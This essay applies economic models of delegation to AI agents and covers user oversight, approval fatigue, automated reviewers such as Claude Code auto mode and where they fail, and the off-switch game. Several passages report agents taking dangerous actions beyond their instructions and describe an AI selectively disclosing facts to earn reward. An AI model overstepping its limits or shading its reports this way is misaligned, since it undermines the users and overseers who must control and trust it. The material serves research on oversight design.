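A client who has kept authority books her favourite hotel if she has learned what the hotels are worth. If only the agent knows, she accepts his proposal, because even his favourite is worth αB to her and a blind choice could be much worse. He then has real authority without formal authority. If she has delegated, he books his own favourite when he knows which it is and otherwise takes her suggestion.

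| | Client keeps authority | Client delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Client's payoff | EB + (1 − E)eαB − G(E) | eαB + (1 − e)EB − G(E) |
| Agent's payoff | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |

For given levels of effort, the columns differ only when both people know what the hotels are worth, which happens with probability Ee. If only one of them knows, that person's favourite is chosen no matter who has the right to decide.

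### Initiative against control

The agent searches until a little more effort would cost him as much as it brings in. When the client keeps authority, his findings matter only if she has none of her own, so his effort satisfies

g′(e) = (1 − E)b.

When she delegates, finding his favourite always gets him b. Without it, he would have received βb whenever she had a suggestion to make, so the gain from succeeding is b − Eβb and his effort satisfies

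g′(e) = (1 − βE)b.

If his cost is e²/2, then g′(e) = e, and delegation raises his effort by E(1 − β)b. This is E, the chance that she would have known enough to overrule him, multiplied by (1 − β)b, what he would have lost if she had.

Suppose B is 1, b is 0.6 and β is 0.5, and the client has a fixed 30% chance of being informed. In the full model, she also chooses her own effort, and she makes less effort once she has delegated. The agent's chance of finding the answer is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% if she keeps authority and 0.85 × 0.6 = 51% if she delegates. Whether the extra nine percentage points make delegation worthwhile for her depends on her congruence.

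| Client's congruence (α) | Her payoff if she keeps authority | Her payoff if she delegates | Gain from his extra search | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.565 | 0.606 | 0.054 | 0.013 |
| 0.6 | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.027 | 0.050 |

The gain is 0.09 × (α − E), because under delegation each of his discoveries gives her α instead of the E she could expect from her own research. The loss is Ee(1 − α), with e at its lower value of 0.42, and comes from cases where she knew better but could no longer overrule him. The gain and loss are equal when α is about 0.71. If she is so well informed that E exceeds α, she would rather he found nothing, so she should keep the decision. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why firms keep decisions about the business they know best.

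Delegation can also make an agent search less. Suppose the travel agent already knows of a hotel that is worth 0.4 to him and that the client would hate. If he has the right to decide and finds nothing better, he books it. Searching can now gain him only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so his effort falls to 20%, less than half its level when the client kept authority. If she delegates but rules out that hotel beforehand, his effort returns to 51%.

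When nobody knows the right answer at the start, an agent works less if the principal takes more interest, because the more often she finds the answer herself, the less his own search is worth to him. In most models of supervision the opposite happens, because both sides know in advance what counts as bad behaviour, such as embezzling money, and more checking deters it. A user who checks that an AI agent has stayed within budget is supervising in this ordinary sense. If she redoes its hotel search, she is doing her own research, which might lead a human agent to put in less effort.

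Authority also affects what the agent shares. Suppose the agent has a list of hotels near the venue that would make the client's own research easier. If he has the final say, he loses nothing by sharing it, since he will use her findings only when he has none. If she can overrule him, he gains from sharing it only if β is greater than e. In the example, β (0.5) is just above e (0.42), so he shares the list. If β were 0.4, he would keep it to himself.

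### How a busy principal loses real authority

A principal can lose control of decisions without giving up any rights. Suppose the client in the example, whose congruence with the agent is 0.9, has three trips to arrange and divides the same amount of attention among them. Her chance of being informed about each trip falls from 30% to 10%. She still approves every booking, but the agent's proposal now determines the booking 49% of the time, up from 29%, because she more often knows too little to choose an alternative.

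Her payoff per trip falls only from 0.565 to 0.537, because the agent has noticed that she seldom overrules him and has raised his effort from 42% to 54%. If his effort had stayed the same, her payoff would have fallen to 0.440. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm should use this effect by giving each boss more subordinates than she can properly supervise. At the best number, the last subordinate hired would lose the firm money if the others' effort stayed the same, but their extra initiative makes up for the loss. A boss with free time could promise not to interfere, but she would be tempted to break the promise whenever she thought she knew better. If she has no time to look, her subordinates can rely on her not to interfere.

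Urgency has a similar effect. When a delay risks a large loss, the principal examines a proposal only briefly, and if her congruence is high enough, she approves it without looking at all. So when a room may sell within the hour, real authority shifts to whoever found it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) warns that an AI system can also gain real authority by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs that managers approve.

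Formal authority is useful even to a principal who knows nothing. If one of the hotels would be worse for her than staying at home, and the agent can prove what he has found, she can withhold approval until he shows that he isn't proposing that one. She can also let him act first and reverse his choice later at some expense, such as a cancellation fee. She will then step in only when a lot is at stake, so he keeps more initiative than if he needed permission for everything.

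### When having to persuade works better

The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model chooses how much to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, instead let an expert choose what to learn about. They find that the principal is sometimes better off keeping the decision and asking the expert for advice.

The expert and the decision-maker have related but different ideal actions. If the expert has the right to decide, he studies his own ideal and acts on it. If he can only advise her through cheap talk, she discounts advice that reflects his interests more than hers, which hurts him as well. He then sometimes does better to gather information that is equally useful to both.

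A numerical version uses the quadratic losses in a companion talk, *Information, Authority, and Communication in Organizations* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019). Suppose the best price for the client and the best price for the travel agent each have a standard deviation of €30, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If the travel agent decides, he finds out his own best price and books at that. The client's expected squared error is then 2 × (1 − 0.8) × 900 = 360, or a typical error of about €19.

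Suppose he can only advise. If he again learned only his own best price, she would expect a best price €50 above average for him to be only €40 above average for her, and would cut his figure accordingly. But he can instead learn her best price exactly and his own only roughly, balanced so that the price he would like is, on average, also right for her. She then has no reason to adjust his figure, and he has no reason to exaggerate it. This halves her expected squared error to 180, a typical error of €13.

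The agent loses something by gathering balanced information, because he would have made no error by his own standards if he had been free to decide. He accepts this loss only if he would lose even more by having his advice discounted, which Deimen and Szalay associate with fat-tailed uncertainty, where extreme cases are relatively common. Once he has gathered the balanced information, it makes no difference who decides, because both would choose the same price. But this doesn't give the client a reason to promise him the decision beforehand, because an agent who expected to decide would study only his own interests.

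In a laboratory experiment with people, Fehrler compared decision-makers who consult several experts individually with ones who let the experts decide as a committee. The theory predicts that experts consulted individually gather at least as much information as committee members do, but that a committee makes better use of what its members learn. The results confirmed this trade-off overall, though individual participants sometimes departed from the theory.

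### Forbidding the safe compromise

A principal can also make an agent search harder by removing the option the agent would choose without searching. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, shows that this can work even when the two agree completely about which choice is best once the facts are known.

His example has three possible situations and three actions. In hotel terms, the best location might be beside the venue (probability 3/8), halfway into town (1/4) or in the centre (3/8), depending on where the evening events are. The client and the agent each lose nothing if the agent books the right hotel, 4 if it books one a step away, and 16 if it books one at the wrong end of town. An agent that hasn't checked where the events are will book the halfway hotel.

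| Each party's expected payoff, before the cost of searching | Halfway hotel allowed | Halfway hotel forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not search | −3 | −7 |
| Agent searches | 0 | −1 |
| Gain from searching | 3 | 6 |

If searching lowers the agent's payoff by 3.5, he won't search while the halfway hotel is available, because what he learns would gain him only 3. If the client forbids that hotel, the gain rises to 6 and he searches. The ban sometimes rules out the right hotel, but the client's payoff still rises from −3 to −1. The agent is 1.5 worse off once the search is counted, but the client could compensate him and still be better off.

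This is almost the reverse of the price cap, which removes an extreme choice because the agent is biased. Szalay's agent has no bias about hotels, but he does all the work of searching and gets only half the benefit. Szalay gives the example of judges, who must either acquit or convict. Having no option in between gives them more reason to study the evidence. The restriction is unnecessary if the agent cares a great deal about being right, and does more harm than good if he hardly cares.

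### Does an AI agent mind if the user overrules it?

All of these effects require the agent to have something to gain or lose. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the travel agent works harder when he has the final say because, without it, he loses (1 − β)b each time his client overrules him. An AI agent that cared only about completing the task, and was as satisfied with the user's choice as with its own, would have a β of 1. Delegation would then add E(1 − β)b = 0 to its effort.

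Hadfield and Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI's rewards so that it has no reason to shirk. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly suggests that most current agents have no hidden agenda, though they may still be misaligned in other ways.

Experiments offer some support. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven language models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as two policies or lives saved in two countries. Their choices were consistent enough to predict other choices correctly about 94% of the time. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. Entries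 written for outcomes a model had ranked high beat entries written for outcomes it had ranked low in 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, no better than chance.

The models could do better work, though. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to, the result beat work done without urging 76.8% of the time. Part of that advantage may come from length, since the essays, abstracts and incident reports also got longer and the judges tended to prefer longer ones. Entries did do worse when winning would fund something harmful, beating those with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Training to avoid harm can therefore affect effort, even though the models' stated preferences did not.

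Promising models payment for correct answers also had no detectable effect in *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), which gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudokus. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that incentives expressed only in words did little, but incentives built into the structure of the task did affect behaviour.

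Neither Zhou and Ackerman nor Belotti and colleagues varied who had the final say, so their results are indirect evidence about authority. Still, telling an agent in its instructions that it has the final say seems similar to the verbal promises that failed. It probably won't make the agent search harder unless training has rewarded the agent for getting its preferred option chosen.

### Where an AI's effort can still fall short

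An AI agent's searches cost money, even if they don't tire the agent. Providers bill for the text a model produces while reasoning, and Belotti and colleagues could set how much some models reasoned. A user who pays by usage can control this cost. If she pays a flat subscription, the company running the agent saves money whenever the agent searches less.

Even if the agent is indifferent to who decides, Aghion and Tirole's model may apply to the company that sets its search budget. Suppose the company earns a commission only if the user books a hotel that the agent found. It loses the commission when she overrules the agent, so it has more reason to pay for a long search if the agent can complete the booking itself.

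Training can also lead an agent to put less effort into finding things out. In an earlier version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe how training on human feedback leads a model to choose outputs that it predicts evaluators will score highly. If evaluators can't see how thorough a search was, a quick and plausible answer may score as well as a careful one. Giving such an agent more authority would not make it search more carefully, because its low effort doesn't come from the risk that the user will overrule it.

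Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, base an economic model on this kind of reward. They assume that the AI's payoff depends only on its conversation with the user, not on what she does afterwards. In their view, it therefore has no incentive to persuade her of anything. But the AI can still be rewarded for the wrong things during the conversation.

In their example, translated to hotels, a user has an acceptable room worth 0 to her. Another hotel is worth 2 if it is both quiet and close to the venue, and −1 otherwise. Each feature is present half the time, independently of the other. The AI knows about both features but can report only one, truthfully. Suppose training rewards the AI for how much its message would improve her expected outcome if she took it at face value. Good news about one feature would make the other hotel worth 0.5 to her on average,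 so the AI's reward is 0.5. Bad news would leave her with the room she already has, so the AI gets no reward.

The AI therefore mentions a good feature whenever there is one. A user who understands this learns only that the hotel has at least one of the two good features, which leaves a one-third chance that it has both. The hotel's expected value to her is then (1/3 × 2) − (2/3 × 1) = 0, the same as the room she already had, so she gains nothing from the advice even though the AI knew everything and never lied. If the AI had instead mentioned a bad feature whenever there was one, she would have gained 0.5 on average.

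The user in this example keeps all the formal authority and sees through the advice. The same conditions made Deimen and Szalay's expert take an interest in his client's needs, because he cared which action she took and was worse off when she discounted his advice. The AI's reward, however, is the same whether or not the user believes it. Having to persuade the user therefore helps only if training makes the agent's reward depend on the consequences of its advice. Immorlica and colleagues mention one way to do this, which is to wait until users have acted before asking how satisfied they are.

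Their assumption fits a chatbot better than an agent that books hotels. They designed the model for AI consultants, though they say it also covers an AI that acts for the user as long as she can veto its actions. An agent whose training rewards it for completing bookings may have something closer to a stake in the outcome. If training also counts rejected proposals as failures, the agent's β falls below 1 and who has authority may matter again. The agent might search harder when it can act alone, or it might learn to propose whatever users tend to accept.

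It is hard to tell from outside which description fits a given agent. Hadfield and Koh note that language models often make choices consistent with maximising expected utility, the standard assumption about people in economics. But they cite doubts about whether the models' preferences are stable, and conclude that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In their view, designers choose when an agent should fill gaps itself and when it should defer, whereas the human motives in the older models are fixed.

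### What remains if effort doesn't depend on authority

The distinction between formal and real authority applies whenever one party knows more than the other, whatever the agent's motivation, because a user who can't evaluate a proposal will usually accept it.

The case for delegating to motivate the agent disappears, however. With the agent's effort fixed at 42% as in the earlier example, a client with a congruence of 0.9 gets 0.565 if she keeps authority and 0.552 if she gives it up. With a congruence of 0.6, she gets 0.476 if she keeps it and 0.426 if she doesn't. The difference is always Ee(1 − α), which can't be negative, so she never gains by giving up authority. This assumes that she overrules the agent only when she actually knows better, that keeping authority places no burden on her, and that it doesn't lead the agent to distort its proposals, as it did in the veto models. Delegation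 may still save her time or let the agent use information that it can't easily convey.

Another of Aghion and Tirole's reasons for delegating also doesn't apply to AI agents. People are more willing to take a job that lets them make some decisions, such as how to dress, and may accept a lower wage for it. A user doesn't have to offer an AI agent such terms to get it to do the work.

She may be able to buy effort directly instead. If she kept authority and paid the same cost of e²/2 herself, she would want effort of (1 − E)αB = 63%, more than the travel agent chose under either arrangement. A higher reasoning setting is a rough way to do this, since it buys more reasoning but doesn't guarantee that the agent will look into the right things. Szalay's ban on compromises would make an agent that was going to search anyway do worse by 1 on average. An agent that wasn't going to search would do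 worse by 4, because it would have to guess between the extremes.

The effect of overload changes the most. When the client divided her attention among three trips, the travel agent's extra effort made up for most of what she lost. If she uses an AI agent whose effort stays at 42%, her payoff per trip falls to 0.440. People who supervise many AI agents at once may therefore give up as much real authority as an overloaded boss does, without getting the extra effort that made the overload worthwhile.

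## What happens to the user's attention when the agent is usually right

Keeping the final say does a user little good if she stops looking at what the agent proposes. Checking takes time, and she gains less from it the more often the agent is right. The models above are about how hard an agent will work for the person in charge, but a newer group is about the person's own effort once an AI does much of the job.

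### An AI in the place of the boss

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) starts from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a boss and a subordinate investigate the options separately. It replaces the boss's research with an AI that learns what every option is worth with probability E, at no extra cost, and always picks the one the organisation prefers. The subordinate is a human employee who has to make an effort to learn the same thing. In one example, the employee drives a partly self-driving truck. He may want to drive too fast or stop for lunch in a friend's town, but he may also handle unusual roadworks better than the AI.

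Suppose a firm's travel coordinator books hotels with such an AI. As before, B and b are what the firm and the coordinator each gain from their own favourite hotel, and α and β are their respective congruence. The coordinator learns what the hotels are worth with probability e, at a disutility to him of g(e).

| | Coordinator decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's payoff | eαB + (1 − e)EB | EB + (1 − E)eαB |
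| Coordinator's payoff | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |
| His effort satisfies | g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b | g′(e) = (1 − E)b |

Like the travel agent, the user works at least as hard when he has the final say as when the AI has it, and he works less under either arrangement when the AI is more reliable. Athey and colleagues call this drop in effort falling "asleep at the wheel". An overloaded boss can encourage a subordinate's initiative because she seldom has time to overrule him, but an AI always has time to overrule the user.

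### How reliable the AI has to be

Suppose the AI decides, b is 1, and the coordinator's cost of effort is e²/2. He then chooses e = 1 − E, and the firm gets [E + α(1 − E)²]B. If α is 0.9, the firm's payoff falls at first as the AI improves, then rises.

| Chance that the AI knows the answer | Coordinator's chance of finding it | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.900B |
| 20% | 80% | 0.776B |
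| 44% | 56% | 0.722B |
| 70% | 30% | 0.781B |
| 89% | 11% | 0.900B |
| 100% | 0% | 1.000B |

The firm's payoff is lowest when the AI has the answer 44% of the time, or 1 − 1/(2α). The payoff returns to its starting level at 2 − 1/α, so the firm gains from having the AI only if it has the answer more than 89% of the time.

The 89% figure depends heavily on setting b to 1, which means that the coordinator always finds the answer when he works alone. The general threshold is 2 − 1/(αb). If b is 0.6, so that he finds the answer only 60% of the time without the AI, the threshold falls to 15%, and if αb is one-half or less, any AI helps. The 89% threshold therefore applies to someone who would otherwise have done the job almost perfectly.

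### Who should have the final say

Athey and colleagues also work out when the firm should let the AI decide. If E is below α, the condition is

(1 − E)/(1 − E/α) ≥ e_H/e_AI,

where e_H is the coordinator's effort when he decides and e_AI his effort when the AI does. According to their working paper, this becomes 1 ≥ αβ when the cost of effort is e²/2. Since neither α nor β can exceed 1, that would mean the AI should always decide. But the result doesn't follow from their own effort conditions, because the working paper turns the ratio of efforts upside down. The correct ratio is (1 − Eβ)/(1 − E), and the condition becomes

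1 − 2α + αβ + E(α − β) ≥ 0.

If α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, the left side is −0.35 + 0.4E, so the AI should decide only if it knows the answer at least 87.5% of the time. Unlike the 89% threshold, this one doesn't depend on b. At 20%, the firm gets 0.830B if the coordinator decides and 0.776B if the AI does. With b at 0.6, the two payoffs are 0.578B and 0.546B, both slightly better than the 0.540B the firm would get with no AI. So an AI can be worth having as an adviser even when it is well below the threshold for making the decision.

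The same slip reverses a remark about how effort responds to incentives. The working paper writes the cost of effort as e^(1+γ)/(1 + γ) and concludes that the AI should decide unless γ is too high. But a high γ favours the AI, because the coordinator then works almost as hard whoever decides. In the example with E at 20%, the AI should decide once γ is above about 4.2. The corrected algebra supports the general conclusion that an organisation that needs the human's effort is more likely to leave the decision with the human. The abstract that Athey and colleagues published in *AEA Papers and Proceedings* gives only this conclusion.

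### Four kinds of AI

Because a better AI can reduce human effort, an organisation may not want the best one available. Athey and colleagues distinguish four cases.

| | Organisation wants the best AI | Organisation gains from a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Human decides | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

A replacement AI is so reliable that the employee's effort hardly matters. An augmentation AI is weaker and advises an employee whose aims are close to the organisation's and whose effort doesn't drop much when he has help. An unreliable AI suits an organisation that can't trust its employee's choices but still needs his research when the AI has no answer. The organisation makes this AI less reliable than is technically possible so that he keeps working.

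An antagonistic AI makes suggestions the human dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid accepting them. Suppose b is 0.6 and the AI has the answer 20% of the time. It suggests a hotel worth 0.8B to the firm and only 0.1b to the coordinator, instead of the firm's favourite. The coordinator's chance of finding a hotel himself rises from 54% to 59%, and the firm's payoff rises from 0.578B to 0.595B. That is a small gain for deliberately giving bad advice, and the model leaves out how the coordinator might respond, such as by turning the AI off.

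A person who uses an agent for her own purposes is both the organisation and the human, so α and β are both 1 and it makes no difference who decides. Suppose b and B are 1 and the agent knows the answer half the time. She halves her effort, and the average quality of her decisions falls from 1 to 0.75. But the burden of her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.125, so her net benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.625. It is then sensible for her to give decisions less attention, but this becomes a problem if other people bear the mistakes or if she overestimates how often the agent is right. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) connects the Athey result to scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising AI systems that outpace the people evaluating them.

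### Accepting advice to save effort

In an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey says that organisations will need to motivate people differently when AI does part of their jobs. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, look at what such a person gains by thinking for herself. Suppose a correct decision earns her R, a wrong one costs her F, and solving the problem takes effort worth c. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and she would be right with probability P_H. She does best to accept its advice unchecked when

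P_AI ≥ P_H − c/(R + F).

(The paper writes γ, β and λ for R, F and c.) If the right hotel earns the user €10, the wrong one costs her €30 and comparing them takes €2 worth of effort, she should accept the AI's choice even when comparing them herself would make her up to five percentage points more likely to choose correctly. The formula closely resembles the ask-or-act rule, in that more effort is worthwhile when there is more to lose. Holstein and colleagues call accepting the AI's choice in such cases overreliance. The term fits best when an employer or a patient needs the more accurate answer and the reviewer gains nothing from the extra work.

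The proposed remedy is a bonus for people who solve a problem themselves and get it right. To exactly offset the effort, the bonus must equal the value of that effort divided by the person's chance of being right (c/P_H). If the effort is worth €2 and the person is right 80% of the time, the bonus is €2.50. In a test of this idea, 180 online participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves.

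| Payment for a correct answer | AI's answer accepted | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p, no bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving any image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving images the AI was unsure about | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Participants mostly learned to collect the flat bonus. The rate at which they chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's own answer rose from 17% without a bonus to 45% with the flat one. The targeted bonus did better on the images that mattered most, those that people classify better than the AI does, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. But participants worked more slowly, so they probably gave fewer correct answers in total, roughly 15.4 each compared with 16.3 without a bonus. The targeted bonus also requires an AI that can identify when it is likely to be wrong, and an agent with that ability could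 simply ask the user about those cases.

### The rising price of attention

Paying people for accuracy becomes more expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a reviewer who can accept an AI's answer as it is or check it first. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who puts in effort e catches a mistake with probability q(e). If she earns R for every correct result, extra effort raises her expected pay at the rate Rp·q′(e), because checking helps only when the AI is wrong.

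Suppose q(e) = e and her effort costs her e² euros, so full attention to one case costs €1. She then chooses e = Rp/2. Half attention costs her 25 cents, but to get it her employer must pay €10 per correct result if the AI is wrong one time in ten, €100 if it is wrong one time in a hundred, and €1,000 if one time in a thousand.

Bastani and Cachon described this paradox in 2025 for particular payment schemes. Yin and colleagues prove that no scheme that pays only for accuracy can avoid it. A better scheme might slow the increase, but the cost still grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear. Random spot checks don't help, because a reviewer who approves everything will pass nearly all of them.

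Yin and colleagues therefore propose planting mistakes. If the employer falsifies the AI's answer in 5% of cases and pays €20 for each one the reviewer corrects, she again gives half her attention. The bonuses average 50 cents per case, however rarely the AI itself errs. The reviewer must not be able to recognise the planted cases without checking them, so the paper suggests reusing real mistakes that people have corrected.

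The method achieved the same statistical precision as its alternatives for about 80% less money in a test on an election survey and about 70% less in a test on protein measurements. These tests had no human reviewers. Yin and colleagues calculated the reviewers' effort from the same kind of formula as above, so the savings are estimates that assume people respond to bonuses as the model predicts. The method is also easier to imagine in a workplace than at home, where users earn no wage for checking and the company that runs the agent would have to plant false requests among their real ones.

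### Advice that ends the search too early

So far the AI has given either a complete answer or none, but advice often settles only part of a question, and this can make a person stop looking into the rest. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a person who hears the AI's advice, decides how much more to find out, and then acts. The person weighs the quality of the decision against the effort of investigating, but the paper evaluates only the quality. It finds that advice can lower the average quality of decisions when three situations are possible, but never when there are only two.

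In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Not treating is worth 0.

| Patient's situation | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without an AI, the doctor runs tests that cost an average of 0.244 per patient, and her decisions are worth 0.364. An AI then identifies the severe patients without error. She treats them all, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. Treatment would harm two-thirds of the other patients and help the rest only a little, so testing them is no longer worthwhile and she sends them all home. The value of her decisions falls by 17.6% because her earlier tests had also found some of the non-severe patients who would benefit from treatment.

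The doctor herself is better off, because her payoff net of the tests rises from 0.120 to 0.300. In a second example, the advice draws a triage worker's attention away from more serious cases and towards routine ones. Chen and colleagues also show that making advice more accurate can worsen decisions before it improves them, and that making advice easier to understand can worsen them too.

As a remedy, they suggest monitoring whether people still order tests, read records and verify answers after getting advice, instead of looking only at their final choices. The theory, which they didn't test on people, implies that a reassuring partial answer may be risky for an agent's user. If the agent reports that both hotels are safe, she may not read the reviews, where she would have learned which one is noisy.

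### What approval prompts catch

The best evidence of how attentive users are in practice comes from coding agents that ask permission before running commands. Users may see dozens or hundreds of these requests in a session, nearly all of them harmless, and their attention gradually declines. This decline is called approval fatigue.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands deserve approval. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the study recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. This test was similar to Yin and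 colleagues' planted mistakes, but without the bonus.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Only six of the commands that testers rejected got past auto mode, so blocking every command caught by either would have raised the total only to 89.6%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

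Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose. By Holstein and colleagues' formula, low stakes are a good reason to approve commands without checking them, so people may be more careful with their own work. The study also used plainly dangerous commands, which should be the easiest for an automated reviewer to recognise.

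Anthropic's data from real sessions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

Even a sensible user might skim most prompts. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, reading a prompt properly takes 5 cents' worth of her time, and she would then recognise a dangerous command 80% of the time. Reading each prompt is worthwhile only if a dangerous command would cost her more than €62.50 on average. Each harmless prompt also gives her reason to think the danger is rarer than she had supposed.

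Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so most try to save their attention for the requests that matter. Other users skip the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and an automated reviewer would give those users a check where they now have none.

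### Approving steps and reviewing plans

The same Claude Code users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan comes up once, before the work begins, and covers many steps, so reading it takes little effort compared with what is at stake. It also concerns things the user knows better than the agent, such as what she wants done and what she wants left alone.

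A prompt about a single command often gives the user little information to judge it by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most informative displays accompany plans and file edits, but most products ask about one command at a time and show only its text.

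Sometimes a user can't judge a step from a description of that step alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie outside the action. For example, a user might reasonably let an agent cancel one hotel booking and, later, make another. She would object to both steps if she saw that the agent meant to cancel the first booking before checking that the second hotel had a room.

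Still, a 39% rejection rate doesn't show that people are good at finding dangers in plans. Many may just have wanted a different approach, and Anthropic's experiment tested only single commands. A plan also can't cover what the agent hasn't discovered yet. If the user approves "book a hotel within walking distance", she hasn't agreed to pay a nonrefundable €510, because neither she nor the agent knew about that rate. She needs to see the plan, and then the few later steps that commit her to something the plan didn't mention.

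### What an automated reviewer can know

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it has to infer what the user wants from what she has written. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions first go through a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning step by step.

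The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or search results. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into approving something, and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in web pages. But the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that job in a search or invented it.

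In this early version, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that went beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. It treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic found no change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

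Permission is easier for automated reviewers to judge when someone has written it down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reviewers on 160 cases in which the same action was sometimes authorised and sometimes not, for instance because a manager had since withdrawn permission for a refund. Two reviewers judged every case correctly. Most of the others both allowed forbidden actions and blocked permitted ones. In a larger test on formal access rules, adding a second reviewer prevented one wrong approval by the best model but blocked 171 legitimate requests.

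An agent's action can be within the user's instructions without being what she prefers. A reviewer can stop the agent from paying for a non-refundable room because nothing in the user's messages authorises it. But if she has never mentioned her bad knee, the reviewer has no grounds to block a refundable hotel by the tram. That booking is cheap, reversible and within her instructions, and the reviewer has no more information about her tastes than the agent does. Records of her past approvals may not show her preferences either. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a system that learns from them could mistake her inattention for a preference.

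An automated reviewer can at least direct the user's remaining attention to actions that are more likely to be dangerous. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and apply auto mode's early error rates to 100,000 actions. The reviewer would block 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. If it referred all of these to the user, about 17% of what she saw would be dangerous, instead of 0.1%. But the other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone looking at them.

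People don't necessarily use that attention well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to review every action approved 40% of those seven. In another group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. Even with fewer prompts to review, these participants approved 46% of the seven.

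The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter. The prompts didn't explain why the model had referred an action, and an explanation might have helped. These approvals were not necessarily all mistakes. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and half of those in the second group agreed to $12 of travel insurance, which some of them may have wanted.

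## When a more capable agent should still defer to the user

An AI system may judge an action better than the person who has to approve it. Anthropic's automated reviewer, for example, caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Whether an agent with better judgment should stop asking the user depends on how often each is wrong and on what the user knows that the agent doesn't.

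### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this problem to a single decision. An agent is considering an action that would be worth U to the user. She knows U, while the agent knows only how likely each value is. The agent has no aims of its own and wants whatever is best for her. It has three options:

- It can act without her approval, which gives her U.
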